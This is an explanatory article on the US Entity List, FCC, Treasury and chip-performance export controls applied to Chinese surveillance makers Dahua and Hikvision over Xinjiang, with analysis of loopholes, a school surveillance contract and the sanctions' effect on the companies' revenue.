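# Dahua and Hikvision in the debate over AI export controls and human rights

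## The two companies and the US restrictions on them

Dahua Technology and Hikvision are Chinese makers of video surveillance equipment, both headquartered in the Binjiang district of Hangzhou. In October 2019 the US government put them on the Entity List, which means that nobody may send them items covered by US export rules without a licence. It cited human rights, having concluded that they were enabling the repression of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and other minorities in Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west. Chinese officials deny the abuses and describe their policy there as counter-terrorism.

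The United States added six more technology companies to the list on the same day, including four of China's best-known AI developers. The listing was an early case of a government using export controls against a particular use of AI, and people still cite it in debates over how to control advanced chips and models. The main US controls on AI since 2022 are instead based on national security and depend mostly on how powerful a chip is. People disagree about what the 2019 restrictions achieved and whether they offer a model for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

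### What the companies make

Both companies were founded in 2001 and trade on the Shenzhen stock exchange. By industry estimates, they were the world's two largest suppliers of surveillance cameras at the time of the listing, with about a third of the market between them. In 2018, the last full year before the listing, Hikvision had revenue of roughly 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) and Dahua roughly 24 billion (about $3.6 billion). China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group, controls Hikvision and held about two-fifths of its shares in 2019. Dahua's largest shareholder is its founder, Fu Liquan.

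Dahua and Hikvision sell cameras, recorders and software that work together. A camera films and compresses the picture. A recorder, which is a box of hard drives, stores the footage from many cameras, and management software lets an operator watch and search it. Analytics software uses AI to find a face in the picture, convert it into a string of numbers and compare that string with those of people on a watchlist. If two strings are close enough, the operator gets an alert. Simpler analytics label the face with attributes such as sex, approximate age or ethnicity. Analytics software can run on a small chip inside the camera, in the recorder, or on a server with graphics processors. In 2019, American firms supplied some of the parts, including processors from Intel and Nvidia and hard drives from Seagate and Western Digital, so a US export restriction could affect the two companies' supply.

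### The reports from Xinjiang

IPVM, an American trade publication that tests and reports on surveillance equipment, put the value of Dahua's and Hikvision's government contracts in Xinjiang at more than $1.2 billion across 11 large projects. One Hikvision project, in Karakax county, called for face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. The total is what local authorities agreed to pay, so it is good evidence that the companies built surveillance systems for them, but weaker evidence of how the police used any one system.

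IPVM also reported on Uyghur analytics, software that tries to classify faces on camera as Uyghur or to raise an alert when it does. In November 2019 it found a Chinese-language Hikvision page advertising a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese, the country's majority. In early 2021 it published Dahua documents describing "Uyghur warnings" for police. Both reports came out after the listing, so they cannot have been its public basis, though people often describe them as coming first. They show that the companies offered or described such a function, but not how many police forces switched it on or how accurate it was.

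Both companies reject the accusations. Dahua has said that it has never developed products aimed at an ethnic group and never will. Hikvision took its page down after IPVM asked about it. It has since pointed to a review it commissioned from Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues. Prosper found no intent to engage in human rights abuses in five Xinjiang police projects, but his finding does not dispute that the projects existed.

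### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is an end-user control, a restriction that depends on who receives an item. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the list, and also writes and enforces rules on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 entities. Twenty are police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight are companies: Dahua, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Meiya Pico and Yixin.

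The process begins when officials find "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts they can articulate, that an organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is well below proof in court. In 2019 BIS relied on foreign policy alone. It determined that the police bodies were engaging in such activities and that the eight companies were enabling them, as part of a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. BIS published no evidence against any single company, so readers have to rely on journalists for details of what Dahua or Hikvision had sold and to whom.

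The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely. The public cannot comment beforehand because the law exempts these rules from the usual notice procedure. The 2019 rule that added Dahua and Hikvision took effect on 9 October, two days after it was signed. Goods already on board a carrier that day could continue to their destination.

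From then on, anyone sending a listed organisation an item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) needed a licence. The phrase covers nearly all kinds of hardware, software and technical knowledge, including things that normally need no licence for China, so it applies to an ordinary American hard drive as well as an AI chip. A licence is required whether the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, and none of the usual licence exceptions is available. The requirement also applies to non-American companies. Within days, the law firm Hogan Lovells warned foreign businesses and universities in *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) that they too had to look carefully at their dealings with the 28 organisations.

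A company may apply for a licence, but BIS applies a presumption of refusal to almost all items, including processors, storage and AI software. The exceptions, which it reviews case by case, are equipment for detecting explosives, radiation and chemical or biological agents, some related software, and certain protective consumer goods and medical products.

The listing does not stop anyone, in the United States or elsewhere, from buying Dahua or Hikvision cameras. It does not freeze the companies' money, and by itself it does not stop Americans from owning their shares. The companies' engineers may still download openly published software, including many machine-learning tools, because published software generally falls outside the EAR. An entry applies to the organisation that BIS names, which left room to dispute whether subsidiaries were covered. BIS added five Hikvision subsidiaries in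 2023.

Foreign-made goods can also fall outside the rules if they contain little enough American content. For China, the general threshold is 25 percent of the item's value, so a $1,000 storage server built in Malaysia and sold to Hikvision could contain up to $250 of American content and still fall outside the rules.

- If the server contains $200 of US parts that need a licence to go to China, the share is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20 percent. The server is outside the EAR and the factory needs no licence.
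- If it contains $300 of such parts, the share is 30 percent. The factory now needs a licence, and BIS will presumably refuse it.
- If it contains $600 of ordinary US parts that anyone may ship to China without a licence, the share is zero, because such parts do not count.

The US restrictions leave a wide gap for everyday components. An American manufacturer may not sell an ordinary hard drive directly to Hikvision, but a foreign assembler can in principle build the same drive into a server and sell the server to Hikvision. Some sensitive items, however, are restricted at a lower threshold of American content, or at any amount. A separate test, the foreign direct product rule, covers certain goods that foreign factories make with specified US technology or equipment, regardless of their American content.

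### Restrictions on selling and on investment

Export controls limit what Dahua and Hikvision can buy, but do not affect their cameras installed in the United States. Other measures limit what the two companies can sell there, and one limits who can invest in them. These measures have different legal grounds from the export controls, and most have little to do with Xinjiang.

| Measure | Aim | Legal ground | What it stops | Which company |
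|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing ban (Section 889, 2018) | Keep the equipment out of federal agencies and their contractors | Act of Congress, on national security grounds | Agencies buying the equipment, or contracting with firms that rely on it | Both |
| Covered List (2021, extended in 2026) | Keep risky equipment off the US market | Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, on a national security finding by Congress | New approvals; since 2026 also the import and marketing of older models for certain uses, and approval of some devices with the companies' components | Both |
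| Investment ban (2021) | Cut off American capital | Executive Order 13959 as amended, covering China's defence and surveillance technology sectors | Americans trading in the company's public securities | Hikvision only |

Congress passed Section 889 more than a year before the Entity List decision, as part of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which the president signed on 13 August 2018. The same act contains the Export Control Reform Act, which BIS later used for the human rights listing. Section 889 bans purchases because of spying risks to the United States, while the listing restricts exports because of the treatment of people in China. The two are easy to confuse because they name the same companies.

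The Covered List, which builds on Section 889, is the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) list of communications and video equipment judged a national security risk. The FCC has power over security cameras because nearly every electronic product needs its approval before anyone may sell it in the United States. In March 2021 the FCC relied on a finding by Congress to add the two companies' products to the list, as Circuit Judge Pan recounted in a federal appeals court opinion on the companies' challenge. In November 2022 the agency adopted rules against approving new equipment on the list, but it left earlier approvals in place, and older models stayed on sale. The court upheld those rules in 2024 except for the definition of "critical infrastructure", which it sent back to the agency.

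On 26 June 2026, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology prohibited the import and marketing of previously approved equipment, using a procedure that the FCC (2025) had set up the previous October. Hikvision and Dahua equipment is on the Covered List only when used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes, and the June prohibition extends only to those uses. The critical infrastructure part is on hold until the FCC has a new definition of that term. An importer may therefore still sell an older, approved Hikvision camera for a corner shop, but not for a police station. People who already own the cameras may keep using them.

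Dealers who stood to lose money objected in the June proceeding, 22 of them using the same template. One reported $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and said the brand accounted for all of its revenue. Another reported $500,000 of inventory. The FCC answered that such losses did not outweigh national security. It also cut a planned 30-day wind-down to 10 days after official publication, because it feared that importers would flood the market in the meantime. No commenter disputed the security concerns, but Hikvision disputed the agency's legal authority. A separate case that Hikvision filed in December 2025 was still before the appeals court at the time of the notice.

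Rules on components in a third FCC order on equipment approval took effect on 13 October 2026. They can keep a device from any manufacturer off the US market if it contains a "logic-bearing" part, such as a processor, from a company on the Covered List. The law firm Wiley explains in *Covered List Roundup* (2026) that this applies only where the component's maker could not itself get approval for the finished product, and gives certain video surveillance equipment with a Hikvision part as one example. The first two cases involved neither Dahua nor Hikvision, but a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei, according to Smalley (2026) in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*. Since December 2025, the FCC has also added whole classes of foreign-made products to the Covered List, such as drones and consumer routers,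 regardless of who makes them. Badgi (2026) examines this expansion beyond the list's original focus on specific high-risk suppliers in *The FCC Covered List*.

The investment ban, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), is the only measure in the table that applies to Hikvision but not Dahua. In a June 2021 notice, OFAC (2021) listed Hikvision for operating in China's surveillance technology sector. Hikvision's parent, CETC, is also on the list, for operating in the defence sector. Americans may not buy or sell the listed companies' publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to give exposure to them. The ban on Hikvision's securities began on 2 August 2021, and existing holders had until 3 June 2022 to sell. In December 2021, OFAC added eight more technology firms. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *OFAC Identifies Eight Chinese Companies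 as Chinese Military Industrial Complex Companies* (2021), OFAC accused them of supporting the biometric tracking of minorities, particularly Uyghurs. The ban is therefore based partly on human rights concerns, alongside military ones.

Dahua was not among the eight companies, and it is not on the list. OFAC's *Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List* (2021) includes each company under every name it uses, so Hikvision has three entries. The only entries under D are Dawning Information Industry, a supercomputer maker, and Dongan Heibao, the former name of an aircraft company. In 2026 OFAC still gave 16 December 2021 as the date of the current version. The mistaken claim that Dahua is listed probably comes from the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies. Officials added Dahua to that list in 2022, but the list does not bar Americans from holding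 a company's shares.

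## From human rights grounds to limits on computing power

US export controls had a human rights purpose before Dahua and Hikvision existed. Since the late 1970s, exporters have needed a licence to send equipment made for policing, such as polygraphs, fingerprint analysers and restraint devices, to most countries other than close allies. According to BIS (2024), officials review applications under these "crime controls" case by case and generally favour approval, unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that someone will use the goods to abuse human rights.

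China has faced a stricter rule since 1990, when Congress suspended licences to export crime control equipment there after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The suspension was still in place when Dahua and Hikvision built their systems in Xinjiang, but it made little difference to them. They made their own cameras, and the American processors and hard drives they bought were general-purpose goods, not police equipment.

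The Entity List has no such gap because it restricts exports by recipient, not by item. BIS began the list in 1997 to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2008 expanded it to cover organisations acting against US national security or foreign policy interests more broadly. BIS appears to have first used it against companies over human rights in the October 2019 listing. By July 2024 it had added 103 organisations for that reason, including the 28 from 2019.

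In October 2020 BIS also extended the human rights test for police equipment to items that it controls for any other reason. If an export needs a licence on national security grounds, for example, officials can now refuse the licence on human rights grounds too. The change does not affect goods that need no licence.

In March 2023, BIS added human rights to the criteria for the Entity List by naming the protection of human rights worldwide as a US foreign policy interest. It had been listing companies on that basis for more than three years, so the amendment mostly put existing practice into the regulations. On the same day, BIS added five Hikvision subsidiaries to the list, which made clear that the restrictions covered them. Wang, in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*, names all five and reports that investment vehicles affiliated with local governments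 own part of them. One of the five subsidiaries is Moyu Haishi Electronic Technology. Moyu is the Chinese name for Karakax, the county where Hikvision's contract called for cameras at mosque entrances.

### The unfinished proposals of 2024

Listing companies one at a time is slow, and a new supplier can take the place of a listed one. In July 2024 BIS proposed two controls that would have applied to whole categories, one to face recognition systems and the other to foreign police and security services.

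BIS had asked the public about face recognition four years earlier and received 22 comments. Eleven favoured controls on end users and end uses over controls on the technology itself. Exporters argued that the technology was too common and changed too fast for a list of restricted items to work, and that a broad list would hold back American companies. Carmakers, for instance, were developing face recognition for keyless entry. BIS therefore proposed a narrow rule that would have required a licence for systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but not for those that unlock a phone, a car or an office door.

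The proposal on security services was much broader. It would have required exporters to get a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List (BIS's catalogue of goods, software and technology with specific export restrictions) if they knew it was going to a "foreign-security end user" in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS defined the term as bodies with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", and others performing those functions, such as data centres, prisons and "reeducation facilities". Fire and ambulance services were exempt. Officials would have reviewed each application and presumed refusal where the risk of abuse was unacceptable. BIS expected the proposal to lead to fewer than 200 applications.

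Neither control has taken effect. BIS extended the comment deadline to 15 October 2024, and in August 2026 the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposed rule.

### Chip controls since 2022

When BIS made these proposals, it already had a second set of controls, based on chip performance. On 7 October 2022 it began to require licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of certain equipment for making advanced chips. BIS justified this mainly by China's use of such technology to produce advanced military systems, in an announcement quoted in JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. It also cited the technology's use in human rights abuses, so the older purpose remained, but the licence requirement did not depend on it. A Chinese weather service with no link to the police needed a licence for a restricted chip just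 as a surveillance company did.

At first, BIS restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the A800, a version of its restricted A100 with a slower connection, and sold it legally in China. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that BIS had put too much weight on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after sale. BIS had also underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP).

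TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and the multiplication largely cancels out that advantage. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations, because they involve zeros, but BIS uses the lower figure without that shortcut. From Nvidia's published speeds, the results for two of its products are:

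- The H200, a data-centre chip for training and running AI models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.
- The GeForce RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, performs about 176.5 trillion. Its TPP is 176.5 × 8, or 1,412.

The main performance threshold is 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H200 scores more than three times that figure, and the gaming card scores less than a third of it. A second test, for chips with high performance relative to their area, starts at 1,600 but does not apply to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

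In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to extend the system. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. It also controlled the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. Small orders were exempt, up to a limit of 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H200s, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

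### Easier chip sales and tighter remote access

In January 2026, the administration made it easier to sell some powerful chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer and faster B200 does not.

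Sellers must meet several conditions listed in the Federal Register. For each product, they may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what they ship to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia delivered 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 50,000 to China and Macau. Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers to keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy as ambiguous and hard to enforce, and argues that the extra chips will help China develop better frontier models.

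The same institute describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" around the controls. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in, say, Malaysia and use it over the internet, so the chip never enters China. BIS restricted this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

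Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). That is about 758 H200s (15,832 TPP each), which would fill 95 eight-chip servers, or roughly 330 B200s (about 36,000 TPP each).

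BIS counts data centres together if their operators have linked them to share work. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s at a site in Malaysia and 300 in Singapore. The two sets of chips amount to about 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP, each under the limit. If the operators have linked the sites, the total is about 12.7 million and the suppliers need a licence.

The 25 percent rule on American content, which lets a foreign server with ordinary US parts go to Hikvision, does not apply to these chips. Operators who already provide more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It also added a general licence requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk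 of diversion. Shipments to American-headquartered customers are exempt if the supplier reports the required details.

The rule's stated purpose is national security. BIS says the computing power could support weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, for example, but none of these involves surveillance of a country's own population. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

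### Where human rights grounds remain

The human rights controls still apply alongside the chip controls. Dahua and Hikvision are still on the Entity List, and protecting human rights is still one of the grounds for adding a company. The two systems also overlap. Under the January 2026 conditions, a sale must not breach any end-user control, so Hikvision cannot use the easier review to obtain H200s. The October 2020 change also lets officials weigh the risk of human rights abuse when anyone applies to export a chip above the threshold.

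The rules offer much less protection below the threshold. Most buyers in China can receive a gaming card without a licence, so officials have no application to review. The remaining safeguard is the Entity List, which works only if the buyer is listed and the card is subject to US rules.

### A school contract in Xinjiang

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched about 420,000 projects approved by authorities in Xinjiang for references to data centres. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) describes one of them, a "smart campus" for Yanqi Vocational Technical School. The school ordered the system in October 2024 for 796,900 yuan, or about $113,000. Critics describe vocational schools in Xinjiang as places of indoctrination and forced assimilation.

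The contract specified 15 Hikvision face recognition devices, five to control access to the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each could store 50,000 faces and identify a person in less than 0.2 seconds. If a student broke a curfew or entered a restricted area, the system would send an alert with a photograph. The contract also specified ten desktop computers from ASUS, a Taiwanese company, with either an Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti or a comparable card from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. A separate computer for video editing was to have a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX 3050.

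All of these cards are below the threshold. Even if the school chose Nvidia for all ten desktops, their combined TPP would be 14,120, less than a single H200's. Monitoring the students of one school takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so BIS could not lower the threshold far enough to cover this system without restricting ordinary gaming computers.

These specifications do not prove that anyone delivered the equipment or switched it on. The project was due for completion by March 2025, but Kondi found no public source confirming its status. The summary on C4ADS's website (2026) is less careful. It presents the tracking as already happening and counts the face recognition hardware as American, although the devices in the contract are Hikvision's. C4ADS warns readers not to infer broader patterns from its case studies. Not all the computing planned for the region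 falls below the threshold. Kondi cites a 2025 Bloomberg analysis of Chinese companies' plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai.

An end-user control would not have caught the Hikvision devices, which the threshold missed. Hikvision was already on the Entity List, but the listing restricts only what the company can receive, so it could still sell the devices to a Chinese school. At most, the listing could have made them harder to build.

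It is less clear whether the rules covered the graphics cards. C4ADS identifies the school's operator as the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and companies. BIS put the Corps on the Entity List in June 2021 over forced labour. If the school is legally part of the Corps, anyone sending it a card subject to US rules needed a licence, however weak the card. If it is a separate organisation, the entry may not have covered it. The 2024 proposal on security services could have removed that doubt, since gaming cards generally fall under a lightly restricted entry on the Commerce Control List. But BIS would still have had to decide whether a school that tracks its students counts as a body that monitors or detains people.

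Even a clear listing might not have stopped the purchase. The school was buying finished computers, and an ASUS desktop assembled outside the United States from ordinary American parts can fall outside the rules, like the foreign-built server with ordinary US hard drives. A manufacturer that sells thousands of gaming cards to a distributor is unlikely to know that ten of them will end up in Yanqi. Kondi similarly points out that resale is very hard to trace once a chip has left its first buyer. Blocking the cards might not have disabled the system either. Kondi attributes the AI processing to the desktops, but the Hikvision devices store faces and identify people themselves.

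A more basic weakness of end-user controls is that officials have to list the right organisation, as C4ADS's other case study shows. China Telecom Xinjiang, part of a state-owned telecoms company, runs at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the Corps. The US Treasury restricts investment in its parent company, but neither company was on the Entity List when C4ADS published its report in May 2026. An American supplier could therefore sell China Telecom Xinjiang most ordinary servers without a licence.

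## What the sanctions changed and what they did not

Gaps like these are one reason critics say the sanctions on Dahua and Hikvision did little. Critics also point out that both companies are still large and profitable, and that Chinese police still buy Hikvision cameras. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) covers the measures under the heading "Limp sanctions". But *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that Chinese companies on the Entity List lost, on average, more than half of their revenue compared with similar unlisted ones. The critics and the study can both be right, because sanctions can reduce companies' revenue without changing what they sell or what the police can buy.

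### Access to American parts

Huang Fanghong, a senior vice president at Hikvision, told investors in October 2019 that the company had begun preparing for the listing a year earlier. Executives said they had stockpiled enough key parts to keep operating for some time. Huang also said on the call, which TechCentral reported, that most of Hikvision's American suppliers were still doing business with it legally and without special licences.

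American chips could still reach Hikvision and Dahua partly because Asian factories make many of them, and foreign-made goods can fall outside the US rules. Ambarella, a Californian company whose chips process video inside cameras, supplied both companies. In November 2019 it told investors that it could still ship some foreign-made chips to blacklisted companies and expected no significant impact, according to Marketplace's *Chinese surveillance companies on U.S. blacklist still using Silicon Valley components*.

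Stockpiles could protect Hikvision only temporarily, and it still relied on Intel, ON Semiconductor and Texas Instruments for higher-end chips. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought Hikvision could replace these with Chinese parts in the medium term, with some loss of performance, and estimated that the ban would leave as much as 80 percent of its sales unaffected. Dahua's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) describes similar precautions, including backup designs and a wider range of suppliers.

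American parts continued to appear in Chinese police purchases. Public security bodies in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital hard drives in roughly the first half of 2022, according to an investigation cited in Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*. That is enough to fill about 30 large recorders that hold 16 drives each. The regional police and 18 local bureaus were themselves on the Entity List by then, but they may have bought the drives from a Chinese distributor, and the rules may not have covered some of the drives.

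In July 2023 IPVM reported on an 85-page contract for a $6 million project that local authorities in Chengmai, a county on the island of Hainan, had awarded in December 2022. The contract specified Hikvision equipment with Nvidia hardware, more than three years after the listing. Nvidia told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". It is unclear from the contract whether Hikvision would have used old stock, bought from a reseller or received chips in breach of the rules. Another company won the contract, so it is evidence of what Hikvision offered but not of a direct sale by Hikvision.

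The listing did not cut Chinese surveillance off from American parts. The October 2024 school contract in Yanqi involved Nvidia or AMD graphics cards, and in 2026 C4ADS found that data centres in the region still required compatibility with American technology. The listing probably made American parts more expensive or harder for Dahua and Hikvision to get, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

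US action against Huawei makes the effect of the 2019 listing harder to estimate. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed many of the chips in Chinese security cameras, and Platonov (2020), in *China's Surveillance Giant Hikvision's Shares Up 11% Thus Far in 2020*, called Hikvision "deeply affiliated" with Huawei's network of partners. During 2020 BIS tightened its rules so that foreign factories could no longer use American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made HiSilicon's most advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei that September. Camera makers, whether or not they were on the Entity List, then had to find other chips. A global chip shortage followed in 2021. If Hikvision or Dahua redesigned a camera or paid more for its processor in those years, the cause may have been the 2019 listing, the controls on Huawei, the shortage or all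 three.

### Unlisted subsidiaries

Subsidiaries may offer another route to American parts. A supplier can normally sell to a legally separate, unlisted subsidiary unless it knows the goods will go on to the listed parent. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes eight "innovative businesses", which make products such as robots, data storage and thermal cameras. They brought in 25.4 billion yuan in 2025, more than a quarter of the group's revenue. None of them was among the five subsidiaries that BIS listed in 2023, which were local companies in Xinjiang.

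BIS tried to close the gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any firm at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations. If Hikvision owned 30 percent of a chip designer and Dahua owned 25 percent, the rule would cover the designer because their combined stake would be 55 percent. Hikvision owns about 48 percent of EZVIZ, its smart home business, so that stake alone would not bring EZVIZ under the rule.

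The United States suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. Cautious suppliers can already find the names of many subsidiaries and affiliates. The FCC requires companies on its Covered List to identify them, and in October 2025 it published those that Dahua had reported, warning that the list was not comprehensive.

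### Revenue and profit

Neither company collapsed after the listing. The table starts with 2018, the last full year before the listing, and uses Hikvision's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) and the companies' later results. Dahua's revenue from 2021 onwards comes from Stock Analysis' *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Income Statement* (2026). Amounts are in billions of yuan, and profit is net profit attributable to shareholders.

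| Year | Hikvision revenue | Hikvision profit | Hikvision overseas share of revenue | Dahua revenue | Dahua profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.8 | 11.4 | 28% | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| 2019 | 57.7 | 12.4 | 28% | 26.1 | 3.2 |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 13.4 | 28% | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 16.8 | 27% | 32.8 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 12.8 | 32% | 30.6 | 2.3 |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 14.1 | 27% (main business only) | 32.2 | 7.4 |
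| 2024 | 92.5 | 12.0 | 34% | 32.2 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 14.2 | 37% | 32.7 | 3.9 |

From 2018 to 2025, Hikvision's revenue grew by 86 percent and Dahua's by 38 percent. Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary* records a 61 percent fall in Dahua's profit in 2024, but the 2023 profit included a large one-off gain from selling its shares in Leapmotor, an electric carmaker. Without that gain, profit would not have risen so sharply in 2023 or fallen so far in 2024.

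Hikvision's profit margin fell from 23 percent in 2018 to 15 percent in 2025, and its growth has stalled. The timing does not clearly point to the Entity List as the cause. Profit rose for two years after the listing, then dropped by 24 percent in 2022, when China was under severe pandemic lockdowns. More recently, Hikvision has been losing sales at home. Revenue from the division that serves public bodies fell from 15.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 12.9 billion in 2025, and revenue from small and medium-sized businesses fell from 12.7 billion to 8.8 billion. Weak Chinese demand explains those falls more easily than a shortage of American parts does.

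Hikvision's overseas revenue rose from about 14 billion yuan in 2018 to 34 billion in 2025, although executives had warned in 2019 that the listing might drive away customers abroad. The company's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows its overseas and innovative businesses together earning more than its traditional domestic business for the first time. Dahua earned about as much abroad as in China in the first half of 2025, according to Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q2 2025 earnings summary*. Both companies might have sold more without the damage to their reputations, but their lost sales in the United States have more to do with the federal purchasing ban and the FCC's rules than with the listing.

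The AI start-ups sanctioned on the same day were more vulnerable because they needed outside money, whereas Dahua and Hikvision had traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange for years by 2019 and could pay for stockpiles and redesigns from their profits. The China Project's *‘Apocalyptic’*, which takes its title from a Chinese AI executive's description of the effects, described nervous investors, departing staff and American companies reluctant to collaborate. The article appeared within weeks of the sanctions and could record only early signs. Megvii's planned flotation in Hong Kong was delayed, but SenseTime floated there in December 2021.

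### What happened to other listed firms

A company's revenue before and after a listing does not show what the listing did, because it might have grown faster or slower anyway. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, who work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, tried to estimate the difference. Of 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, they found 149 with enough financial data between 2012 and 2024. They grouped these firms by the year in which BIS listed them and compared each group with firms that were not yet on the list, giving more weight to those that had looked similar beforehand. This method is called difference-in-differences:

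effect of listing = change at listed firms − change at comparable unlisted firms

Suppose a listed firm's revenue rises from 100 million yuan to 105 million while that of comparable firms rises from 100 million to 250 million. The listed firm has grown, but its revenue is 58 percent below what the comparison would predict. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the listing.

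Albertson and colleagues found that over five years, listed firms' revenue was on average 58 percent lower, employment 33 percent lower and total assets 36 percent lower. They found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which measures a firm's ability to meet its debts. They concluded that listing makes firms smaller without usually driving them out of business. Their data are not well suited to showing whether firms survive, because they include only firms with at least three years of results after listing and so omit any that closed sooner. The researchers also could not see whether firms had moved business into new, unlisted companies.

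The averages are a poor guide to Dahua and Hikvision because both companies are much larger than the average firm in the sample. Before it was listed, the average firm had revenue of about 700 million yuan and 637 employees. Hikvision's 2018 revenue was 71 times as high, and Dahua's was 34 times. A large manufacturer can buy a year's supply of chips in advance or assign hundreds of engineers to a new design, which would be hard for a firm with 637 employees.

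The estimated loss of revenue also grows over time, from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five. If Hikvision had lost 82 percent by 2024, its revenue without the listing would have been 92.5 ÷ 0.18, or about 514 billion yuan, ten times its 2018 level. The same calculation for Dahua gives 179 billion, more than seven times its 2018 level. Neither figure is believable for a camera maker in a slowing market. The listing may have reduced the companies' growth, but by far less than the average estimate implies.

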